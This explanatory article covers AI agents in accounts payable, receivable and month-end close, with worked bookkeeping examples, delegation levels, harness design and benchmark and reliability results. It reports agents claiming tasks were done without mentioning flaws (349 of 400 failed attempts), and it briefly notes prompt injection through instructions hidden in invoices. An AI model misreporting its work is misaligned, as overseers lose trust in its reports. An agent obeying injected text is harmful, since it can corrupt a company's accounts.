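# AI agents in invoicing, billing and accounting, and what they need before they can run unsupervised

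## What is an AI agent, and what does invoicing and billing work involve?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or creating a bill, and writes a structured request for it (a tool call). A program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model reads it and chooses again until the task is done. An agent connected to a company's accounting software can record a supplier's bill, invoice a customer or send a payment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, finds no consensus on how to define the term. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the software developer Willison settled on a short definition that fits accounting well: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

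An AI agent with the right tools can change a company's accounts itself, while a chatbot only answers questions. If a clerk pastes an invoice into a chatbot and asks whether it looks right, the reply may be excellent, but the clerk still has to open the accounting software and make any changes.

Older automation can change the accounts, but only by following fixed steps. A typical script reads the order number on an invoice, finds the order, compares the totals, records the bill if they agree and otherwise puts it in a queue for a clerk. It cannot handle a case its programmer did not foresee. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance directs the model and its tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. A model with access to tools is therefore not necessarily an agent. IBM Research's *Large language models revolutionized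 AI. LLM agents are what’s next* gives the example of a model that looks up a fact in a company's HR database by following steps an engineer has scripted, which is still a fixed workflow. According to IMDA, most business systems fall between the two, using fixed rules for some steps and letting the model decide others.

### The bookkeeping

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as debits and credits, which must add up to the same amount. Debit and credit simply mean the left and right columns. Things a company owns, such as cash, stock and the money its customers owe it, go up with a debit and down with a credit, and so do expenses. Debts and revenue go up with a credit and down with a debit.

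A transaction recorded in this form is called a journal entry. OpenStax's *Use Journal Entries to Record Transactions and Post to T-Accounts*, from a university textbook, follows a small printing company through January. On the 5th, the company buys equipment for $3,500 and promises to pay within the month, so the bookkeeper debits Equipment and credits Accounts Payable for $3,500 each. On the 18th, the company pays, and the bookkeeper debits Accounts Payable and credits Cash. Nicolet College's course text explains that the ledger holds the same information as the journal, sorted by account. In the printing company's ledger, the Cash account shows debits of $32,300 and credits of $7,500 for the month, which leaves a balance of $24,800.

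Accounts payable is the money a company owes its suppliers, and also the work of checking and paying their invoices. Accounts receivable is the money customers owe the company, and also the work of billing them and recording what they pay. When the printing company does a $5,500 job on the 10th and bills the customer for it, the bookkeeper debits Accounts Receivable and credits Service Revenue. The revenue counts from the 10th, even though the cash doesn't arrive until the 23rd.

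Reconciliation means comparing two records that should agree, then explaining or correcting each difference. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), a test of language models by a seller of accounting software, includes a simple example. The bank reports a balance of $8,200, while the company's ledger shows $9,700. The difference is a $1,500 deposit that the company has recorded but the bank has not yet processed, so neither record needs correcting.

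In the month-end close, a company completes, adjusts and checks that month's accounts before reporting them. Some adjustments are mechanical. In another task from DualEntry, a company has paid $12,000 for a year's insurance, and each month the accountant moves $1,000 from Prepaid Insurance to Insurance Expense. Other adjustments depend on an estimate that someone has to justify. If customers owe a company $250,000 and it expects not to collect 3% of it, it needs an allowance of $7,500. If it has already set aside $4,500, the accountant adds $3,000.

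Checking that debits equal credits catches many errors, but it misses a wrong amount entered on both sides. If a bookkeeper records a $4,750 purchase as a $5,200 debit and a $5,200 credit, the books still balance but are wrong by $450.

### One supplier invoice

Suppose a company orders 100 units at $50 each. The warehouse receives 95 and keeps them. The supplier's invoice bills 100 units at $52. (Tax and shipping are left aside.)

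The standard check on an invoice is the three-way match, which compares it with the purchase order and the record of what arrived. The accountant Averkamp writes in *What is the three-way match?* that the purpose is to avoid paying an incorrect and perhaps fraudulent invoice.

| Document | Units | Price per unit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase order | 100 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Receiving record | 95 | – | – |
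| Supplier's invoice | 100 | $52 | $5,200 |
| Amount owed | 95 | $50 | $4,750 |

The match fails because the invoice includes five units that never arrived and charges $2 too much for every unit. The company owes the agreed price for the units it received, which is 95 × $50 = $4,750, or $450 less than the invoice total.

This follows from sales law as well as good practice. Under *Part IV Performance of the Contract* (2015) of the UK's Sale of Goods Act, a buyer may reject a short delivery, but must pay for it at the contract rate if they accept it. New York's commercial code has the same rule for accepted goods, and the New York State Senate's *Effect of Acceptance; Notice of Breach; Burden of Establishing Breach After Acceptance* (2014) adds that the buyer must notify the seller of a breach within a reasonable time or lose any remedy for it. A buyer who pays the smaller sum therefore also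 has to write to the supplier about the short delivery.

The entries come in two steps, because goods and invoices seldom arrive on the same day. ERPNext's *Purchase Cycle Ledger Impact* sets out the usual sequence for one ERP system, the kind of business software that holds a company's orders, stock, invoices and accounts. A purchase order by itself creates no entry. Applied to this delivery, the sequence gives:

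| Event | Debit | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95 units arrive | Stock $4,750 | Received but not billed $4,750 |
| Company records the bill | Received but not billed $4,750 | Accounts Payable $4,750 |

The middle account returns to zero, and the company has $4,750 of stock and a debt of $4,750. Other systems record the same debt differently. SAP's *Reducing Invoices* describes software that keeps the original invoice and posts a credit memo for the reduction, which is $450 here. The software can also produce a letter of complaint to the supplier.

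The letter has to include two questions, where the five missing units are and why the price is $52, because the answers affect how much the company owes. If the five units are never coming, the supplier should issue a credit note for the whole $450. If they are still on the way, the company will owe another $250 when they arrive, and the supplier only has to credit the $200 it overcharged on 100 units. If someone in purchasing agreed to $52 on the phone and forgot to update the order, the company owes 95 × $52 = $4,940 today. None of the three documents shows which is true, so $4,750 is the amount they support until the supplier replies.

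Some accounting software posts an invoice before anyone has resolved a discrepancy. SAP's *Posting Quantity Variances* describes a system that posts the full invoiced amount when an invoice covers more units than the company received and nobody reduces it. The system treats the missing goods as still to come, and if they never arrive, a balance stays open until someone deals with it. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* sets a stricter rule, under which the order, the receiving report and the invoice must agree before the university pays. Services produce no receiving report, so the finance office compares only the order and the invoice, which gives it less information to check the invoice against.

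### One customer payment

On the other side of the business, a customer might have two unpaid invoices, one for $6,000 and one for $3,500, and send a single payment of $9,400, which is $100 less than the $9,500 total.

The bookkeeper can easily record the cash by debiting Cash $9,400 and crediting Accounts Receivable $9,400. That leaves $100 on the customer's account, but nothing yet shows which invoice it belongs to. The customer may have paid the $6,000 invoice in full and $3,400 of the $3,500 invoice, or $5,900 of the first and all of the second, or deducted part of the $100 from each.

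Oracle's *Understanding Invoice Match with Deduction (TI Code 17)* lists common reasons for a short payment: damaged goods, discounts the customer did not earn, billing errors, refusal to pay shipping or tax, and shortages in the shipment. An experienced clerk would check a few of these against the figures. A 2% discount for early payment would be $120 on the larger invoice, $70 on the smaller and $190 on both, so it does not explain the $100 shortfall. A round sum looks more like a claim for a damaged item, or perhaps a bank fee, but that is a guess. Customers often send a note with a payment, which might give the reason. Otherwise, someone has to ask.

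When a customer pays $100 less than the invoice amount, how the company records the difference depends on the reason for it. If goods arrived damaged and the company accepts the claim, it issues a credit note, and its net sales fall by $100. If the company billed the wrong price, it corrects the invoice and should also check whether next month's invoice will have the same mistake. If the customer took a discount it hadn't earned, it still owes the $100. If a bank kept the $100 as a fee and the company had agreed to cover such fees, the customer has paid in full and the company records the $100 as an expense.

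A write-off would bring the customer's account to zero by debiting Bad Debt Expense $100 and crediting Accounts Receivable $100. The entry would balance, but it would record that the customer owes $100 and will not pay, which nobody has established. It would overstate both sales and bad debts in the damaged-goods case, and in the discount case the company would give up money it could have collected.

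Companies do accept small differences. SAP's *Payment Differences* describes software that automatically posts any difference within limits the company has set, as an amount and as a percentage. At a large company, $100 might well fall within them. In that case, a person has authorized the write-off by deciding in advance how much the company would rather lose than investigate. This is quite different from a clerk or an agent choosing a write-off because it makes the books agree. Above the limits, SAP lets the company either record a partial payment and keep the original invoice open, or close the invoice and carry the $100 forward as a new item on the customer's account.

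Neither treatment holds up the cash. With Oracle's deduction method, the company enters the payment immediately while another person looks into the shortfall.

### Three degrees of delegation

A company that hands this work to an agent has to decide what the agent may do before a person looks at it.

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent drafts the entries and a person posts them to the ledger. The agent compares the order, the receiving record and the invoice, then prepares a bill for $4,750 and a letter to the supplier. Accounting software makes this easy. In ERPNext, for example, a saved draft doesn't affect the ledger until it is submitted. In DualEntry's benchmark, the models also save their records as drafts in a test company and never post them.

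In the next arrangement, the agent acts after approval. It presents the same bill and letter, and a person only has to decide whether to approve them. If they do, the agent posts the bill and sends the letter. This requires giving the agent access to the ledger and perhaps to the bank, so the company depends on its software to stop the agent from doing anything the person didn't approve.

In the third, which is what "unsupervised" means, the agent acts and people check later. The agent records a bill in the ledger, and may pay it, before anyone looks at it. People can still set limits beforehand, answer the agent's questions and examine samples afterwards, but no one approves each action. Of the four levels of human involvement in IMDA's framework, the closest is the one where the agent needs no approval as it works and the company may audit its actions afterwards.

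Other published scales have more levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Unsupervised billing does not require that much autonomy, since an agent that cannot explain a missing $100 should be able to ask someone. The fourth of five levels in *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ExxonMobil, is a better fit. At that level, people set the goals and constraints in advance and stay available for exceptions, but do not oversee individual steps.

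Both papers distinguish what an agent can do from what a company lets it do. A company may require a very capable agent to ask before every action, yet let a less capable one run alone on a narrow, simple task. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at their first three levels, where people still supervise any action the agent takes. Much of their reasoning depends on whether someone can undo the action. In accounting, this varies widely between steps. A bookkeeper can reverse a wrong bill with a second entry, but a payment to the wrong bank account may be impossible to recover.

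An agent can also lose some or all of its permission to act alone. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that a company has cleared to act alone under certain market conditions. When those conditions no longer hold, the agent must work within smaller limits, get human approval or only make recommendations, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. A billing agent could be restricted in the same way after a change of ERP system, for example.

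So the degree of delegation depends more on the action than on the agent. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. It already makes smaller payments unsupervised. A company might let one agent post bills that match exactly without approval, require approval for the $4,750 bill, and allow the agent only to draft a write-off of the customer's $100.

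## How does an agent carry out a task with tools?

The model inside an agent only produces text and never touches the ledger. A separate program, the harness, reads that text and carries out or blocks any action requested in it. This lets a company allow one agent to post some bills but only draft others. The company can also write its limits into the model's instructions, and the model will usually follow them, but a limit that has to hold even when the model makes a mistake belongs in the harness or the accounting software.

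### The loop

At the start of a task, the harness sends the model a goal, such as "process this invoice", along with the company's standing instructions and a list of tools. For each tool, the list gives a name, a short description and the arguments it takes. The model then replies either in ordinary text or with a tool call, which might look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "create_bill",
  "arguments": {
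    "purchase_order": "PO-1042",
    "quantity": 95,
    "unit_price": 50.00,
    "status": "draft"
  }
}
```

AI companies use slightly different formats for tool calls, but every call names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness checks that the tool exists, that this agent may use it and that the arguments have the right form. If the model wrote "ninety-five" where the tool expects a number, the harness would reject the call. It would accept 100, even if that were the wrong quantity, because 100 is a number.

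When a call passes these checks, the harness runs it under a login that the company has set up and adds the result or any error message to a running record of the task. The harness then sends the model the whole record, so that the model can correct its mistakes and choose its next call. The model has no other memory between calls. The record also includes text from suppliers' documents, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can influence the agent (prompt injection).

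The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, and nothing in the loop checks whether the work is finished. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on bookkeeping tasks with a plain loop of this kind. It treats any reply without a tool call as the final answer, and demands an answer after 500 steps or 5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words).

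The pattern goes back to *ReAct*, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues presented in 2023. Earlier work had mostly used language models either to reason in text or to pick actions. In ReAct, the model alternated between the two. It wrote a thought, took an action such as searching Wikipedia, and read the result before writing its next thought, so an unexpected result could change the plan. Today's models produce structured tool calls, but they still think, act and observe in that order.

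### Connecting a model to business software

A developer has to write each tool, which used to mean writing a separate connector for every pairing of a harness with a piece of business software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, lets one connector work with many harnesses.

The maker of an ERP system, or anyone else with access to it, writes a small program called an MCP server. When an agent starts up, its harness requests a list of tools from the server and passes their names, descriptions and argument formats to the model. If the model calls a tool, the harness forwards the call to the server, which translates it into the ERP system's own commands and sends back the result.

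The protocol leaves the company to decide what the agent may do. A server can label a tool as read-only, but the label is just a claim by whoever wrote the server. If an agent only needs to read records, it is safer to give it a login that cannot change them.

If a system has no MCP server, an agent can write short programs that use the system's API, its interface for other software. Or it can work through the screen as a clerk would, by looking at the page, clicking and typing.

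### The short delivery as a series of calls

Take the supplier who billed 100 units at $52, when the company had ordered 100 at $50 and received 95. An agent might process that invoice in nine calls:

| | Tool call | Effect | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read the invoice | Reads only | 100 units at $52, order PO-1042 |
| 2 | Search for bills with the same invoice number | Reads only | None, so no sign of a duplicate |
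| 3 | Get the purchase order | Reads only | 100 units at $50 |
| 4 | Get deliveries for the order | Reads only | 95 units |
| 5 | Search messages about the order | Reads only | Nothing on the price or the missing units |
| 6 | Look up the policy on mismatched invoices | Reads only | Bill what arrived at the order price, and write to the supplier |
| 7 | Create a draft bill | Changes records | Draft for 95 × $50 = $4,750 |
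| 8 | Post the bill | Changes the ledger | The company owes $4,750 |
| 9 | Email the supplier | Sends a message outside the company | Asks about the five units and the price |

The agent can repeat the first six calls without affecting anything. A bookkeeper can undo calls 7 and 8, but nobody can take back the email sent in call 9. If the company wants a person to approve the bill, the harness has to pause before call 8.

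None of the nine calls pays the supplier. If a company doesn't give the agent a payment tool or any other way to reach the bank, the agent can't pay anyone, even if it misjudges an invoice.

Call 5, the message search, is easy to skip, but its result can change the bill. If an email had agreed to the $52 price, an agent that skipped the search would miss it and post $4,750, and nothing in the bill would show that the search was skipped.

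### What can go wrong

The agent first has to read the documents correctly. If it misread the invoice price as $50, it would notice the five missing units but not the overcharge. Leading models now seldom make that kind of mistake on a clean page. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test in which agents did 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which the agents saw only as screenshots. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% and GPT-6 Astra 99.9% on 50 of the tasks. These models lost nearly all their points on the other two, which involved following a drawn line.

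Documents from professional work are harder. In Surge AI's *Benchmarks*, models score at most 35% on a test of PDFs that experts use in their jobs and 38.3% on a test of complicated workbooks. Both tests also require reasoning about the contents, so misreading probably doesn't explain all of the errors.

An agent can also fail because it never opens the document it needs. Benchek and colleagues print parts of a run in which the model Muse Spark 1.1 checked how a law firm had recorded costs it advanced for clients. Over 19 turns and 41 tool calls, the model listed the files, read the firm's method, filtered the ledger for one client's case and ran a script to look for similar bills elsewhere. The firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense when they belonged in the account for client advances, but the model concluded that the ledger needed no correction. It had found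 the bills but hadn't opened the addendum that settled how to treat them. It also took the account's zero balance as evidence that the ledger was correct, though the balance could also be zero because the $23,500 was missing.

Company policy can also be hard for agents to follow. Call 6 returned one short rule, but a real policy may run to many pages, with exceptions that depend on each other. Surge AI's HANDBOOK.md test gives agents a 100-page company handbook to follow while using internal tools and MCP servers. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 52.3%.

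An agent must also keep track of what it has already found. The figure of 95 units from call 4 has to reach call 7 unchanged, which is easy in a task of nine calls and much harder in one of 300. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and when a long task fills that space, many harnesses replace the record with a summary. Each summary may drop a detail the agent needs later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer method in the company's coding tool, Codex, in which the model keeps notes and can search the earlier record.

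Long tasks are also difficult because the facts can change while the agent works. In the invoice task, the agent might get a message that the five missing units have just arrived. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, sends some agents new messages partway through. The agents often missed these messages, and they also lost track of constraints in their original instructions.

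Error messages don't reliably show whether a step succeeded. If the connection drops after the ERP system has saved a bill but before the reply arrives, the agent sees an error and may create the bill again unless it checks. A wrong amount produces no error message, so the agent has to find it by checking its own work. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents spent less than 7% of their budget on detecting and repairing their own mistakes.

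Running the agent again often doesn't correct its mistakes. Artificial Analysis found that, for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items the model got wrong in every attempt. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that had lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

It is harder to test whether an agent asks questions at the right times. Some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* require information that the agent can get only by asking a simulated user, but agents often guessed instead. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at this. It says the model asks when the answer could change the outcome, and if nobody replies, makes sensible assumptions on small matters but waits on consequential decisions. That would be the right behavior for a billing agent, but many benchmarks don't test it. Benchek and colleagues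 left out tasks that needed a person's input, though they acknowledged that accountants constantly have to decide whether to ask or assume. A high score on such a test doesn't show whether an agent would query the $52 price or just pay it.

### Does a better harness help?

Better software around the model might fix some of these problems. Benchek and colleagues tested this with Ramp, which sells corporate cards and finance software. Most of the researchers work at Mercor, a company that builds tests and training data for AI models. They worked with Ramp to build a harness that mirrors the one Ramp uses internally, and compared it with the plain loop. Both setups gave the models the same 91 tools for files, email, code and accounting.

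The Ramp harness blocks a call if the agent has already made an identical one, which prevents endless loops. It gives each agent only the tools its task requires (an allowlist), checks the arguments before running a call, and returns an error if the model calls a tool it can't use. Calls that only read data can run in parallel, but calls that change records run one at a time to avoid conflicts. An agent can also start subagents, each of which runs its own loop and returns the result of a smaller job, such as reading one long document.

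The block on repeated calls would stop the agent from creating the same $4,750 bill twice, but only if the second call matched the first exactly. A second call with a different date or a reworded note would get through. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the agent from rereading a bill after changing it.

Across eight models, the Ramp harness raised the share of grading criteria met by an average of only 1.2 percentage points. Most of that came from Grok 4.5, which went from 40.8% to 48.3%. Without Grok 4.5, the average gain was 0.3 points, and no other model's change was statistically significant. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1, did slightly worse with the harness, losing 0.8 and 2.8 points respectively. Subagents made no obvious difference. Claude Fable 5 started more of them than any other model, 4.9 per task, and did not improve.

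A company probably can't make its agents much more accurate by improving the harness alone, because the models already used their tools well and mostly went wrong in reasoning about what they had found. Benchek and colleagues expect progress to come mainly from better models. Their comparison doesn't measure Ramp's product, because it left out the specialized skills and the learning from past work that Ramp has built for its own agents.

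We learn much less about safety from this experiment, because the grader was given only the agent's final message. An agent could have posted a bill twice on the way to a correct answer and still received the same score, even though preventing the duplicate could be worth a lot to a company.

### How well do agents operate an ERP system?

Inspecting the records afterwards is a better way to find out whether an agent leaves them in order. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) does this with ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo 19, a widely used open-source ERP system. In a typical task, the agent has to fill customer orders on time and at the lowest cost, using stock, outside suppliers or the factory. Some tasks also require it to invoice the customer or bill a deposit. The instructions contain some of the rules, and the agent has to find the others in notes on the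 supplier, customer and product records.

Ten practitioners with at least five years' experience of ERP systems helped define 29 kinds of task. Rana and Ivanov expressed each kind as a mathematical problem, with rules to satisfy and usually a cost to minimize, and a solver computed the best possible result. A program then generated the instructions, the starting records, a correct solution and the checks from that specification. This keeps the checks consistent with the instructions, but a mistake in the specification would affect all four.

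An easy task has about 56 checks and a hard one about 123. They examine the final state of the database and accept any route to it. For example, if two suppliers offer the same price and delivery time, the agent may choose either. The checks also require that new purchase orders refer to the sales orders they serve and that the agent leave unrelated records alone. An agent that does nothing scores zero on every task. By comparison, Rana and Ivanov point out that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a well-known older test.

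In 15,000 attempts, agents followed every rule only 25.9% of the time and reached the best possible result 17.4% of the time. When they did follow every rule, their plans averaged 93.4 out of 100 for optimality. They mostly failed by breaking an explicit rule, and much less often by choosing an expensive plan. Breaking a rule is the worse failure in billing because an invoice that ignores the deposit rule is wrong, while a company can tolerate paying slightly too much for parts.

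Rana and Ivanov also compared three ways of working with the same Odoo records. The success rates below are for all models combined, and a task counts as solved if the agent solved it at least once in five attempts.

| How the agent worked | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Cost per task, GPT-5.5 | Cost per task, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code and the API | 70.5% | 22.3% | $5.28 | $5.37 |
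| Browser, with page elements as text | 46.5% | 7.7% | $17.65 | $76.88 |
| Screenshots and clicks | 56.0% | 9.5% | $16.25 | $32.71 |

Claude Opus 4.7's success rates were 60.7% with code, 44.3% in the text-based browser and 38.3% with screenshots. Screenshots seem to do better than the browser when results for all models are combined, but that is probably because the researchers stopped the screenshot tests of two weaker models early, after more than 500 attempts had earned no points.

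All of these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and the two strongest ran at medium reasoning effort, so current models would probably do much better. On AutomationBench, another test of business workflows, OpenAI reports 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reports 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Code tools are still cheaper than the browser with newer models. In Artificial Analysis' office tasks, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher with code tools than in the browser, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 per attempt with code tools, compared with $2.90 in the browser. A company whose accounting system has an API or an MCP server should connect its agent that way, and have the agent use the screen only for systems that offer no other way to connect.

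### How well do agents use a screen?

Three models scored 98% in Artificial Analysis' test of short office tasks. The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are much longer, taking a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 used an average of 318 tool calls per task.

In one of these tasks, the agent submits an expense claim through an old reimbursement portal. It has to follow a PDF tutorial, find the correct amount in messy receipts and trace the order through email and bank records. Some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier report. During the task, a new email changes what the agent has to do, and the agent must spot an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

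Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Results can be reported as partial credit, the share of checkpoints the agent meets, or as full completion, which counts a task only if the agent meets all of them. The research group Epoch AI charts full completion, which is more informative for accounting. With 27 equal checkpoints, an agent that filed a claim for the wrong amount but got everything else right would still earn 96% partial credit.

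The earliest scores in the table below come from *OSWorld 2.0* itself, and the scores for Claude Opus 5 come from the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. The rest come from tables by OpenAI and Anthropic, which list only partial-credit scores on the tasks that work without internet access.

| Model | Version of the test | Partial credit | Full completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
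| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, offline tasks | 72.6% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline tasks | 79.5% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.1, offline tasks | 81.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1, offline tasks | 87.2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline tasks | 89.3% | – |

Progress has been fast, but a little slower than the table suggests. GPT-6 Astra scores 6.9 points higher on version 2.1 than on 2.0, so part of the rise probably comes from the change of test. Scores also vary with the setup within version 2.0. Snorkel AI lists another result for Claude Opus 5, at the same effort setting, with only 31.4% of tasks completed in full. Steel.dev, which collects these scores, warns that successive releases changed the tasks and the grading.

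OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Forty minutes is less than half the median time for a skilled person.

OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 2026. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, it scores 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Snorkel AI ranks it first on the current version of that test, with a pass rate of 47.5%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. Epoch AI gave six models, including these two, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

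## How reliable must an agent be before nobody checks each action?

Before a company stops approving every action, it needs evidence that the agent's errors are rare and cheap enough that checking for them would cost more than it saves. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, since clerks make mistakes too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

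### How errors build up over a task

Suppose a task takes ten steps and an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If tasks took 300 steps, the same agent would finish only about 5% of them without an error. To finish 90% without an error, it would have to average no more than about one error in 2,850 steps.

This arithmetic treats every error as fatal, which is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and fix its mistakes. If it repaired half its errors, each step would in effect be 99.5% reliable, and ten steps would succeed about 95% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, from the evaluation organization METR, attributes models' growing ability to do longer tasks mainly to their being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

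Some differences between runs are also harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of identical tasks and found that agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order. The arguments they passed to those tools varied more, but this variation was not significantly related to success. This may not hold for posting a bill, where the quantity and price are arguments.

The arithmetic overstates reliability when an early error makes later work wrong. Suppose an agent mistakenly spreads the company's $12,000 payment for a year's insurance over ten months. It will record $1,200 of expense each month instead of $1,000. Every later entry follows the schedule, and a comparison with the previous month shows nothing unusual, but the accounts are wrong all year. A test that starts each month from correct books would miss this error. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found a related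 effect across 23,392 runs, with reliability falling more than proportionally as tasks became longer and more complex. The paper's explanation is that longer tasks give errors more room to accumulate and involve more stored information that can be corrupted.

### Passing once and passing every time

Researchers use two measures with similar names when they test an agent repeatedly on the same task. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. It suits programming, where a developer can run automatic tests on eight attempts and keep one that works. A company usually has no such test for a bill, and it posts the agent's first attempt.

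Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Their benchmark gives agents customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, then compares the final database with the correct one. If an agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates for that task are

```text
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
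```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. With six successes in ten attempts, for example, 15 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 33%. Only six pairs contain two failures, so pass@2 is 87%.

Agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. An agent that always solves one of a test's two tasks and solves the other 60% of the time has an average success rate of 80%. Its pass^8 is about 51%, the average of 100% for the first task and 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, for the second. If it solved each task 80% of the time, its pass^8 would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The table compares this agent with two others that have the same average success rate.

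| Where the agent succeeds | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always on four tasks in five, never on the fifth | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always on half the tasks, 60% of the time on the rest | 80% | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 80% of the time on every task | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |

Even for a single task, the chance that k attempts all succeed equals the success rate raised to the power k only if the attempts are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that they often aren't.

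The average still predicts how many errors to expect. Given 1,000 different invoices from the same mix of work, each of these agents would get about 200 wrong. But a company could safely use the first agent on four out of five kinds of invoice, once it knew which kind fails. The third agent is equally risky on every kind, so nobody can tell in advance which invoices to check. A company should therefore ask for results from repeated runs, broken down by type of work, before it decides what to leave unchecked. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly argues that an average doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each task or how precise the measurement is, and that the second problem calls for confidence intervals.

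Real agents resemble the second row more than the third. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in Yao and colleagues' test, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%.

### What repeated tests found in 2026

Agents are still inconsistent on hard tasks. On Benchek and colleagues' bookkeeping tasks, the best agent result was 21.5% for solving a task at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), but only 2.6% for solving it in all eight (pass^8). *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes 24 tasks that an agent passed at least once in repeated runs, only 12 of which it passed every time. The variation was concentrated in certain tasks, and the typical task got almost the same score on each run. Variation also depended on the model, with results on the same set of tasks varying for 18% of tasks with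 the steadiest model and 46% with the least steady.

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, made the most thorough comparison. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistant work with files and the web. They ran each task five times unchanged. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of dates and data. For each task, they scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, while one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.04.

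The models had become much more accurate over those two years but only slightly more reliable. Failing tools and changed formats caused them few problems. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more, though the latest models were generally a little less sensitive to it. A company that rewords its agent's standing instructions should therefore test the agent again. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

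Newer models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, but the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for billing. The study's newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so today's models may well do better.

### Time horizons

Reliability can also be expressed as the length of task an agent can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures length by the time a human expert needs. METR gives agents more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and takes the points where the curve crosses 50% and 80% as the agent's time horizons. GPT-5, from OpenAI, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

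Horizons have grown quickly since. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The same model's 80% horizon in February 2026 was about an hour. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, describes capabilities in AI research as getting harder to measure.

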